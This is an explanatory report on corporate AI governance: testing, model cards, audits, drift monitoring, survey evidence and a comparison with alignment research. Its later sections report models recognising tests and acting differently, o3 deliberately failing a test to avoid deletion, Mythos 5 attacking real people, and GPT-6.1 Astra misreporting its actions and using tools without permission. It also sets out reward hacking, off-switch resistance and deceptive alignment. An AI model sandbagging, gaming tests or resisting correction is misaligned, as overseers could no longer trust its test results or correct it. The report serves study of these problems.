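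Image models are harder to test, because an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. Sokalski and colleagues were more concerned about attackers who poison a model's training data or the feedback it receives in use. Their examples were compromised MRI scans and manipulated traffic lights. Limiting access and recording where the data came from protect against poisoning better than any test of the finished model, which may behave normally until it receives the attacker's chosen input.

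### Scores, cards and datasheets

Auditors can make little use of a test that nobody recorded. *The ML Test Score*, by Google engineers Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), set out testing and monitoring as a checklist of 28 items, seven each on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. The items include whether a simpler model would do as well, whether quality holds up for important groups of users, and whether the team can quickly return to an earlier version. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly.

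The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team that earns 5, 4 and 6 points in the first three sections but only half a point for monitoring therefore scores 0.5, which Breck and colleagues took as a warning of possible serious gaps in reliability. This is the scheme's best rule, because extensive testing before launch can't make up for ignoring a model afterward. But the score depends on whether a team runs its tests, not on how well the model does on them, and only one item deals directly with fairness.

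In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that a short document accompany each trained model. A model card states what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, what data the developers used and how the model performed. They wanted developers to report performance for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because an overall accuracy figure can hide differences between them. Their card for a smile detector, for example, showed that when the detector labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

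In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues did not want the answers automated, because they hoped the questions would make the creators think about their data.

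With a datasheet, a validator at the hospital might have noticed that the outcome column recorded spending rather than illness. However, both documents depend on writers who know about a problem and are willing to write it down, and a vendor describing its own product may meet neither condition.

### The internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) arranges these pieces into an ordered procedure. Auditors who work for the company but did not build the system carry it out, starting before launch.

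| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use and who might suffer from it | Review of the use case, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the system and whom it affects | Map of stakeholders, notes from interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records that development should have left | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
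| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the failures by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to do | Plan for fixing problems, final report |

The ranking of failures comes from engineering fields such as aerospace, where teams list every way a part might fail and what would happen if it did. The procedure resembles the independent validation that bank supervisors required, but auditors start with the people the system affects and examine the model later. That order would have suited an audit of the hospital algorithm, because the fault was in the algorithm's purpose. Auditors can also recommend against launching a system.

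Internal auditors can see training data and plans that outsiders cannot, and can act before anyone is harmed. But they work for the company, and Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias them. Their paper illustrates the procedure with hypothetical products, so it explains how to run an audit but offers no evidence that companies running one do less harm.

### Monitoring after release

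Sokalski and colleagues wanted dashboards to show boards, executives and programme managers whether each measure was improving or getting worse. They wanted the company to be able to respond if bias emerged or a model began to use prohibited attributes.

KPMG also sold this as a product. *Artificial Intelligence in Control with Watson OpenScale* (2019), a sales sheet for a joint offering with IBM, promised "real-time visibility" from a single console. The sheet used KPMG's own terms loosely. It called the fourth pillar "scalability" in one place and "resilience" in another, and described it mainly as the ability to work with different technical systems.

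Credit modellers already had a standard measure of drift, the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bins and compare each bin's actual share, a, with the share they expected from past data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the bins are loan lengths, and salespeople have started steering weak borrowers towards short loans.

| Loan length | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
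|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Short | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher one indicates a major change. With only 100 new loans, chance alone would push the index above 0.06 about one time in twenty. With 10,000, the shift is certainly real, but the index is still in the range that needs no action.

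The bank could lose a lot of money while the index stays in its safe range. If it makes 10,000 loans a month, 1,000 more of them are now short ones than it expected. Suppose those borrowers score 8% but really have the 20% chance of default from the earlier example. The bank would then lose, on average, 600,000 dollars on each month's lending.

The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the mix of cases has changed, not whether the change is harmful. If the default risk of short loans changes, that shows up only in defaults, which may take a year or more to arrive. In the meantime, the bank can watch for early signs such as a missed first payment. Calculating the fairness ratio on each month's decisions takes little extra work because it requires no repayment data.

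### Three assumptions

All this testing depends on the company knowing what the system is for. A credit model has one use, so a tester can list the relevant groups, decide which errors matter most and write down what is out of scope. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, from drafting letters to editing code, so the company can test only those it has thought of.

The test data must also resemble the cases the system will meet. The literature recommended monitoring because the two diverge over time, a problem that machine-learning researchers studied as distributional shift.

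The third assumption is that a system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. The business texts rarely stated this, and for a credit model they hardly needed to, because the formula gives the same applicant the same score in the laboratory and at the branch. Exceptions required a person who wanted to cheat, as with the system that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME, or Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

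### Models that recognise a test

Recent language models can detect signs of a test even when nobody designed them to cheat. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model with 70 billion parameters in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), and it could separate test prompts from real-world ones. It also correctly labelled existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represented those tests as artificial. However, a distinction that researchers can detect inside a model may not affect what the model does.

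Newer models often consider in their reasoning whether they are being evaluated. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on tests that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on leading models before release. They found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

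The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it then behaved differently. Anthropic's own audit, which cheema (2026) examined in the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, came closer to measuring that. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema objected, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

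Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested come closer to showing how that awareness affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. If the result holds widely, a model that recognises when it is being tested will look safer than it is.

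A passed test can be much weaker evidence that a model is sound if flawed models can recognise the test and behave well during it. If 20 of 100 candidate models have a serious flaw, and a test catches 90% of flawed models and passes every sound one, it stops 18. About 2% of the 82 that pass are flawed. If the flawed models also recognise the test and behave well two-thirds of the time, it stops only 6, and about 15% of the 94 that pass are flawed. The test and the paperwork are the same in both cases. A failure is still conclusive, because every sound model passes.

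Models can also use such awareness to do badly on purpose. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that included a hidden warning that any model that scored well would be deleted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. A company that tests for dangerous skills could underestimate a model that does this.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. During one of AISI's own security evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replicated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,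 that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

A company can make its tests more realistic, for example by replaying real work, but that may not be enough. UK AISI found in other research that all the models it tested could, when prompted, reliably distinguish its scenarios from deployment data. Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside evaluators needed access to a model's internals so they could look for awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in its visible reasoning. Enterprise guides had asked for explanations of a model's decisions, but not to detect this awareness.

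### A release that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's test results. This literature had recommended that kind of control, a release gate, which stops a product from going further if it fails its tests. OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead, because the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help.

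*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported, from an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

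Comparing a new version with the last one is ordinary practice from the ML Test Score, but the measures were new. No enterprise guide of 2019 included a check of whether a bank's credit model was honest about its own actions, because a credit model doesn't take actions. A tester can check an agent's honesty by comparing its account of the work with a log of what it did, provided the log is reliable.

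OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company can enforce a release test despite commercial pressure. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched three other models that same month. The cancellation is weaker evidence that the tests catch most problems. GPT-6.1 Astra failed visibly, and nobody can count the faults that a model showed only when it did not detect a test. OpenAI also wrote the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how close earlier models came to failing.

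Testing just before release also comes late for a developer that uses its own models. A bank could leave its loan model switched off until validation was complete, but an AI agent may be able to do damage while its developers are still training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the final version could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on another company in July, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes checks that start earlier, with isolated environments during research and alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model.

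## Did companies follow the advice?

By 2022 about half of large companies said they had a responsible-AI programme, and most of those called it limited. It is much harder to establish whether the programmes protected anyone, because nearly all the evidence comes from asking managers what their companies did. Managers can confirm that a policy exists, but finding out whether it works means checking whether staff follow it, whether it changes their decisions and whether fewer people are harmed.

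### What the surveys asked

KPMG's most striking figure is its least well supported. Sokalski and colleagues reported that 70% of leaders did not know how to govern algorithms. Their only source was a KPMG article from the previous year about including AI in audits, and they did not describe the sample or state the question asked. The 70% might include both a chief executive who had never thought about algorithms and a risk manager choosing between two frameworks.

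McKinsey documented its yearly online survey far better. *The state of AI in 2020* (2020) drew on 2,395 respondents from many countries and industries, of whom 1,151 worked for organisations that had adopted AI. McKinsey asked this smaller group which risks their organisation considered relevant and which it was working to reduce. The table gives the percentages for six of the ten risks.

| Risk | Relevant, 2019 | Relevant, 2020 | Working on it, 2019 | Working on it, 2020 |
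|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 62 | 62 | 48 | 51 |
| Regulatory compliance | 50 | 48 | 35 | 38 |
| Privacy | 45 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| Explainability | 39 | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| Equity and fairness | 26 | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| Physical safety | 16 | 19 | 11 | 15 |

In a year, companies made real progress on explainability, the consultants' favourite subject, but almost none on fairness. If every organisation working on fairness also considered it relevant, more than half of those that saw the risk were acting on it. The larger problem was that about three-quarters of respondents did not name fairness as a relevant risk.

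A factory whose only model predicts when a pump will fail has little reason to worry about fairness, and predictive maintenance was among the common uses of AI in the survey. A McKinsey partner therefore went too far in commenting that fairness should concern organisations in any industry. McKinsey did not report what share of the companies scoring borrowers or job applicants ignored fairness, which would be a more useful figure.

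A year later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021), a survey with 1,013 respondents at organisations using AI, asked why companies left some risks alone. The most common answer was that they lacked the capacity to deal with every risk and had to choose. Among companies that earned less from AI, 29% were unsure how exposed they were, compared with 17% of those that earned the most. Respondents in emerging economies were more likely than others to say that formal assessments had shown that prevention would cost more than an incident.

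That last answer may be an honest calculation, but it probably includes only the company's own costs. Suppose a bank can spend 50,000 dollars on a check that would catch a faulty model, and the model would otherwise cost the bank 20,000 dollars in complaints. Skipping the check saves the bank 30,000 dollars but costs its customers 200,000 dollars in wrongly refused loans.

BCG surveyed managers at 1,034 organisations with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue, and 35% said they had fully implemented their responsible-AI programme. BCG then scored each organisation on 21 further questions and placed only 21% in its top stage. It concluded that about 55% of all the organisations were less advanced than they believed.

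In 2022 BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,093 executives in 96 countries. According to BCG's announcement of *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (2022), 84% thought responsible AI belonged on top management's agenda and 52% had a programme, but 79% of those programmes were limited in scale and scope. That leaves about 11% of companies with a programme that was not limited, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement's figure of 25% for companies with comprehensive programmes.

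The most negative results came from the smallest sample. FICO, an analytics software company, sponsored a 2021 survey of 100 senior data and analytics executives by the research firm Corinium. In the survey, 65% said their company could not explain how its models reached specific decisions, and only 20% monitored their live models for fairness and ethics. FICO's *It's 2021. Do You Know What Your AI Is Doing?* (2021) also reported that 73% had struggled to get executives to support responsible AI. The true figure for monitoring could easily be anywhere between 12% and 28%, even if Corinium had chosen its 100 executives at random.

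### How far to believe them

KPMG, McKinsey, BCG and FICO all sold help with the problem they were measuring. As sponsors, they also chose the questions, the pass mark and the headline, so they could have made the problem look larger without inventing any answers.

When KPMG (2019) announced its AI in Control framework, Sander Klous, who led the work, said that most executives "don't trust the analytics" behind their organisations' decisions. According to the footnote, 35% had a high level of trust, so his claim counted executives with moderate trust as having none. The underlying poll, which KPMG's *Uncover the full potential of artificial intelligence* dates to July 2017, was also about data and analytics in general, not just AI.

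The pass mark matters just as much. BCG's top stage required maturity in all seven areas that it measured, from data privacy to fairness. Imagine that 80% of companies are mature in each area and that the areas are independent of one another. The share mature in all seven is then

0.8⁷ = 0.21

or 21%, which happens to be BCG's own figure. Real companies that do well in one area tend to do well in others, so the calculation shows only that a demanding definition can make a fairly healthy group of companies look poor.

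Executives may err in the other direction, by overstating their companies' progress. BCG's respondents had to be directly involved in developing, using or managing an AI system, so many were assessing their own work. "Fully implemented" could mean that every model had passed a review or only that the legal department had approved a policy. A manager at head office may also not know that a team abroad skips the review.

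BCG compared managers' general claims about implementation with the same managers' answers to more detailed questions, and presented the difference as a gap between perception and reality. Managers who claimed full implementation often admitted to gaps when asked about particulars. Auditors could use this finding, but it doesn't establish how far either answer was from what the company actually did.

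The sponsors' and executives' biases skew the results in opposite directions, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable than any one percentage. For example, McKinsey's finding that companies worked on cybersecurity far more often than on fairness is fairly solid, because the same people answered both questions and McKinsey could sell advice on either topic.

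### Inside the companies

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly held in late 2019. They included engineers, lawyers, product managers and policy staff, and 21 of them worked in the United States. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. A company could therefore have truthfully told a survey that it had started a programme when only one volunteer was working on it.

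For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", staff whose jobs included company-wide responsibility for ethics, and two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties. The researchers also drew on their observations of the industry, including meetings among ethics owners.

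Both groups said the main obstacle was that their employers measured and rewarded staff by revenue, clicks and launches, none of which reflect harm prevented. Some of Rakova's interviewees tried to express their work in such measures by arguing that a fault is cheaper to fix before launch than after. Volunteers found it hard to account for the work in their performance reviews. In several companies, management created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models due for release to customers.

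Companies had been advised in the literature to name an accountable owner for each model, but staff at the companies studied were still negotiating who was responsible for ethics. One of Rakova's interviewees ran into the question of whose job it was when raising algorithmic fairness, and many interviewees described the topic as close to taboo. Metcalf's interviewees disagreed about whether ethics belonged with lawyers, researchers, product designers or the people responsible for corporate good works.

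Few people working on responsible AI had the power to stop a project. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team told Rakova and colleagues that senior people made the decisions and were not open to scrutiny. When the researchers presented early results at a workshop, several groups of participants independently recommended giving people at every level, from individual employees to the board, a veto that other considerations could not override. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that an ethics review would fail if product teams found it a pointless obstacle, because "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

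Outside pressure helped most. Rakova's interviewees said their organisations usually acted after bad press or when the law required it, and some used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. One interviewee collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Nearly all of Metcalf's interviewees said outside criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. Inside the company, a senior sponsor, support from the legal team, a review built into the normal development process and a way to raise concerns with management all helped. Rakova and colleagues found such support emerging in some organisations, but it was not yet widespread.

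The samples were small and, in Rakova's case, found largely through acquaintances. The interviewees had chosen difficult work and may have been more frustrated than their colleagues. Two of the paper's four authors, Rakova and Chowdhury, worked at Accenture, which advised companies on this subject. But the interviewees had little to gain from describing their own lack of influence, and facts such as who was paid for the work are harder to exaggerate than a maturity score. The interviews can't show how common these conditions were, but they do explain how a company could have principles, a committee and a job title for ethics while its products stayed the same.

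Metcalf and colleagues also pointed out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Some of the advice may have worked without leaving public evidence. Because of this silence, companies also copied one another's responses to scandals and learned little from successes that weren't made public.

In a later report, *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf traced part of the difficulty to scale. Technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, but harms depend on particular circumstances. A company can send a fairness checklist to every team in a week, but somebody still has to know why a postal code means something different in Chicago than in Amsterdam.

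### Amsterdam and its algorithm

Amsterdam was KPMG's main showcase for its framework. When KPMG announced the project in February 2019, the algorithm sorted residents' reports but did not yet prioritise them, the step most likely to lead to neighbourhoods being treated differently. The city planned to add that step soon.

KPMG brought a catalogue of 106 typical controls for 78 potential risks. The city had its own ethical guidelines, written with scientists from the University of Amsterdam, where Klous was also a professor. Ger Baron, the city's chief technology officer, wanted KPMG to help develop a method for screening and approving algorithms, so the project was meant to be useful beyond this one system.

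KPMG described the project in a press release, a sales brochure and *Controlling AI*, but reported no results in any of them. The intended outcome was greater public confidence in a safe and well-maintained city. KPMG did not say whether the algorithm had been unfair to any neighbourhood, which of the 106 controls the city adopted or what anyone changed. The case shows only that a city hired KPMG and took the subject seriously.

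In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms they used. Amsterdam's first entries included the algorithm that sorted residents' reports. Unlike a private audit, a register lets outsiders see that a system exists and ask about it.

The city then tried its methods on a harder case, Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The developers found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background too often, and they adjusted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, and the city abandoned it.

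Smart Check is better evidence of a working control than anything KPMG published about Amsterdam, because the city ran a test, got a bad result and stopped. It is also discouraging, because a careful team with political support and a public commitment to fairness still could not build a model it was willing to use. KPMG's accounts do not connect its framework to that decision, so the city's own pilot deserves the credit.

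### Google's outside council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members included several academics, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to advise Google on questions raised by the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition.

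More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. They argued that her views contradicted Google's stated values. One of the academics, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google said the council could not work as it had hoped and dissolved it before its first meeting.

Some people thought Google had chosen the council's members badly, and others took the episode as proof that a council with a real range of opinion could not survive there. Either way, Google had created the council by announcement and could end it the same way. The members never gave any advice, so the case cannot be used to judge whether outside advice would have changed a product.

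The episode suggests that employees had more influence than the council, which had prestige but no authority. Google needed its employees, and they got their way in little more than a week. A year earlier, their protests over a military contract had led Google to let the contract lapse and write its AI principles.

### Ethics washing

Critics accused companies of "ethics washing", or using ethical language to improve their image or hold off regulation without changing what they did. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group, made the charge in 2019 against the group's own guidelines, after other members had dropped "red lines" against uses such as lethal autonomous weapons.

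Some insiders partly agreed, including an engineer who told Metcalf and colleagues that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". At ethics events in Silicon Valley, the researchers routinely heard people present ethics as a way for companies to regulate themselves and avoid government regulation. The researchers themselves worried that even sincere staff could turn ethics into checklists and training courses, complete them all, and come away believing that the company had dealt with the matter.

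The surveys partly support the critics. More than 40% of BCG's respondents gave business benefits as their main reason for pursuing responsible AI, more than twice the share that chose reducing risk. A company that mainly wants the benefits of looking responsible can get many of them without testing its models. BCG thought the result was good news, and it may be, since a profitable programme is more likely to survive a budget cut.

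Defenders reply that a public promise gives staff and critics something to hold the company to. Google's employees did this when they compared an appointment with the company's stated values. Rakova's interviewees could raise reputational risk in a meeting partly because their employer had a reputation for responsibility to lose. One of Metcalf's interviewees said of such efforts, "It's got some flaws, but you know, at least it's something."

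A promise to "value fairness" is too vague for outsiders to check. Google's 2018 principles included a more specific pledge not to build AI for weapons, and journalists noticed at once when Google removed it in February 2025. But outsiders had no power to keep the pledge in place. Promises work best when someone with leverage, such as a regulator, a large customer or a workforce that is hard to replace, wants to enforce them.

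### Programmes and incidents

More companies now have programmes, though comparisons over time are rough. Accenture's *Responsible AI From Compliance To Confidence* placed 1,000 companies in four stages of maturity. Of these, 8% had only established principles, 78% had built a programme, 14% had put responsible AI into practice, and none had reached the top stage, "pioneer". The 92% with at least a programme is much higher than the 52% that BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review found in 2022, but the definitions differ, and Accenture sells services that help companies climb its stages.

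AI systems have changed faster than companies' programmes for controlling them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) described wider use of AI, including a growing number of agents, although most organisations were still experimenting or running pilots. A programme built around a list of credit and hiring models may score well on a maturity scale but not cover an agent that a sales team started using last month. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stronger evidence than a survey answer because an outside auditor has checked the company's procedures, but it too is mainly evidence about procedures.

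The surveys disagree on whether governance is associated with fewer incidents. In the 2022 study by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, nearly a quarter of respondents reported an AI failure, which could range from a technical lapse to harm to a community. Organisations that treated responsible AI as box-ticking were more likely to have had a failure than the 16% the study classed as leaders. BCG's announcement gives no figure for the difference.

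In McKinsey's 2020 survey, companies that earned the most from AI were three times as likely as others to have a clear governance framework (42% against 14%). They were also more likely to say that their models had performed badly during the pandemic. McKinsey attributed this to their heavier use of AI, which meant they had more models that could go wrong.

Incident counts can be misleading, as an example with two hypothetical companies shows. The first runs 10 models with little monitoring. Two fail during the year, and the company notices one. The second runs 40 models under better controls. Four fail, and its monitoring detects all of them. The second company's failure rate is half the first's (10% against 20%), but it reports four incidents and the first reports one.

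The result for box-tickers has a different weakness, because a recent embarrassing failure may make a manager more likely to call the company's programme a box-ticking exercise. Leaders may also be richer companies with better engineers that would have had fewer failures under any policy.

To find out whether the controls work, outsiders would have to run the same tests on similar models at companies that use the controls and companies that don't. The New York regulator did part of this for one lender, Goldman Sachs, when it analysed Apple Card applications itself instead of asking whether the bank had a fairness policy.

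## What did it share with technical alignment research, and what did it leave out?

Even a company that followed all of this advice would have had controls only for the failures its advisers had in mind. In the same years, technical alignment researchers were describing other failures, most of which can occur only in a system that acts in the world or plans ahead. To these researchers, control meant that people could still correct a system once it did the task better than they could, and auditors in 2019 had no test for that.

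### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The best-known list of these failures came partly from inside the industry, as three of its six authors worked at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It mostly avoided superintelligent machines, on the grounds that such scenarios led to speculation without precision, and used the example of a fictional robot that cleans offices. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying things and repeating whatever earns a high reward.

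"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces two of its five problems to a badly written reward. One is negative side effects. If the designers reward a robot only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase in its path whenever that is faster. The designers can deduct points for the vase, but they cannot list everything in an office that might break.

The other is reward hacking, in which the system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose. Suppose an office has ten messes, and the robot loses a point for each mess it can see at the end of an hour. It scores minus one if it cleans nine of them but zero if it switches off its camera, so a robot that learns only from the points will learn to switch the camera off.

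The third problem, scalable oversight, arises when people can judge the work but lack the resources to do so often. If the robot cleans 1,000 offices and inspectors examine 20 of them thoroughly, it must learn from a simpler check in the other 980, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can pass that check by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

The last two problems concern learning. Safe exploration means trying new methods without causing a disaster. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift means that conditions differ from those in training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office without indicating any uncertainty.

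Some of the examples were real. In one experiment, an automated search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues also described a kind of advertising system that any large retailer might have run. It shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer measure which ads are useful.

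### The robot and its off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). AI developers usually build a machine to achieve a fixed objective as well as possible. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere. A sufficiently capable machine then has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it, because a correction would stop it from achieving its current objective.

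Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) give the reason it might disable its off switch: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot only needs to be able to predict that it can't deliver coffee without power, so it could do this without a survival instinct.

Russell's remedy was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this mathematically. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth zero. If the person always decides correctly, then

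value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

But the person may decide wrongly. If that happens with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so waiting is better than acting only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so e must be below 5%. In this example, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is, so a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

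*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows more generally that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The 95% case shows that uncertainty may not be enough. Russell's remedy is therefore weakest when a machine has good grounds for confidence and its supervisor is tired.

The evidence from deployed systems was weaker than the theory. The main example in Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is social media software that maximises clicks and, according to Russell, learns to make people's clicking more predictable. The supporting reference is a magazine article that Russell co-wrote.

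McKinsey suggested reviewing a model's purpose to guard against manipulation. Such a review might stop a company that intends to manipulate people, but it would be less effective against software that ends up manipulating them because doing so increases clicks.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens if training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Training is itself a search for the weights that score best, and sometimes those weights might form a program that considers several plans and picks the one that ranks highest by some internal measure. Developers choose what training rewards, but not that internal measure.

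In their simplest example, a system learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. It could have learned to head for doors or for red things, and its training record would look the same. If it learned to head for red things, it would travel efficiently to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. This differs from ordinary drift, in which a model becomes less accurate, because the system is as skilled as before but uses that skill to reach something other than the door.

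Their most worrying case is deceptive alignment. A robot moves on a small grid, and training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets five runs, and the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, training permanently changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that can work this out will look perfectly trained until training ends. With 1,000 runs after training, it would reach B 1,000 times by waiting, compared with once by going there during training.

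Hubinger and colleagues thought this required that the system's objective extend beyond a single round of training, that the system have some model of what training rewards, and that it expect the threat of modification to end. They wrote that the conditions under which training produces such systems were "very poorly understood", and in 2019 they supported their case with argument and toy examples.

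They also wrote that image classifiers do not, in general, search for anything. A loan model like the one in the earlier examples doesn't either.

### Comparing the two, problem by problem

| Alignment problem | Nearest advice to companies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Monitor for drift | Researchers also wanted the system to detect unfamiliar cases itself |
| Scalable oversight | Have people review decisions | Companies assumed that the reviewer could judge the output |
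| Safe exploration | Run a controlled pilot | A pilot limits how far a product can do harm, not what it tries |
| Side effects | Check for harm to any stakeholder | Companies looked for harm to people they could name |
| Wrong objective | Check that changes have not compromised the goal | The check takes the goal as sound |
| Reward hacking | Limit access, to stop people gaming the model | The system itself does the gaming |
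| Resistance to correction | Prepare a shutdown procedure and a fallback | The procedure assumes a passive system |
| Deceptive alignment | None | Good test results may be part of the problem |

Drift is the closest match, and both literatures even used the term "concept drift". Amodei and colleagues added a mathematical account of what monitoring can miss. Let x be a case's attributes and y its outcome, with p₀ describing the training data and p* the cases that arrive later. One common method assumes

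p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

If the mix of cases changes but each kind of case still turns out as it used to, the company can estimate future results by weighting each old case by p*(x)/p₀(x).

In the earlier loan example, long loans fell from 50% to 40% of the total and short ones rose from 20% to 30%, so old long loans get a weight of 0.8 and old short ones 1.5. Suppose 8% of long loans, 6% of medium ones and 4% of short ones used to default. If those rates stay the same, as the weighting assumes, the overall default rate will fall from 6.6% to 6.2%. But if the extra short-term borrowers are the weak ones whom salespeople steered there, and 20% of them default while the other rates stay the same, the overall rate will rise to 7.8%. Amodei and colleagues warned that nobody can test the assumption without knowing the new outcomes, so the model can fail without anyone noticing.

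The two literatures differed over what should happen next. A bank can examine a report each month and retrain the model. Amodei and colleagues imagined a system that controls a power grid and confidently overloads it. A monthly report would be useless in that case. They wanted such a system to recognise its own ignorance and then act cautiously or ask a person.

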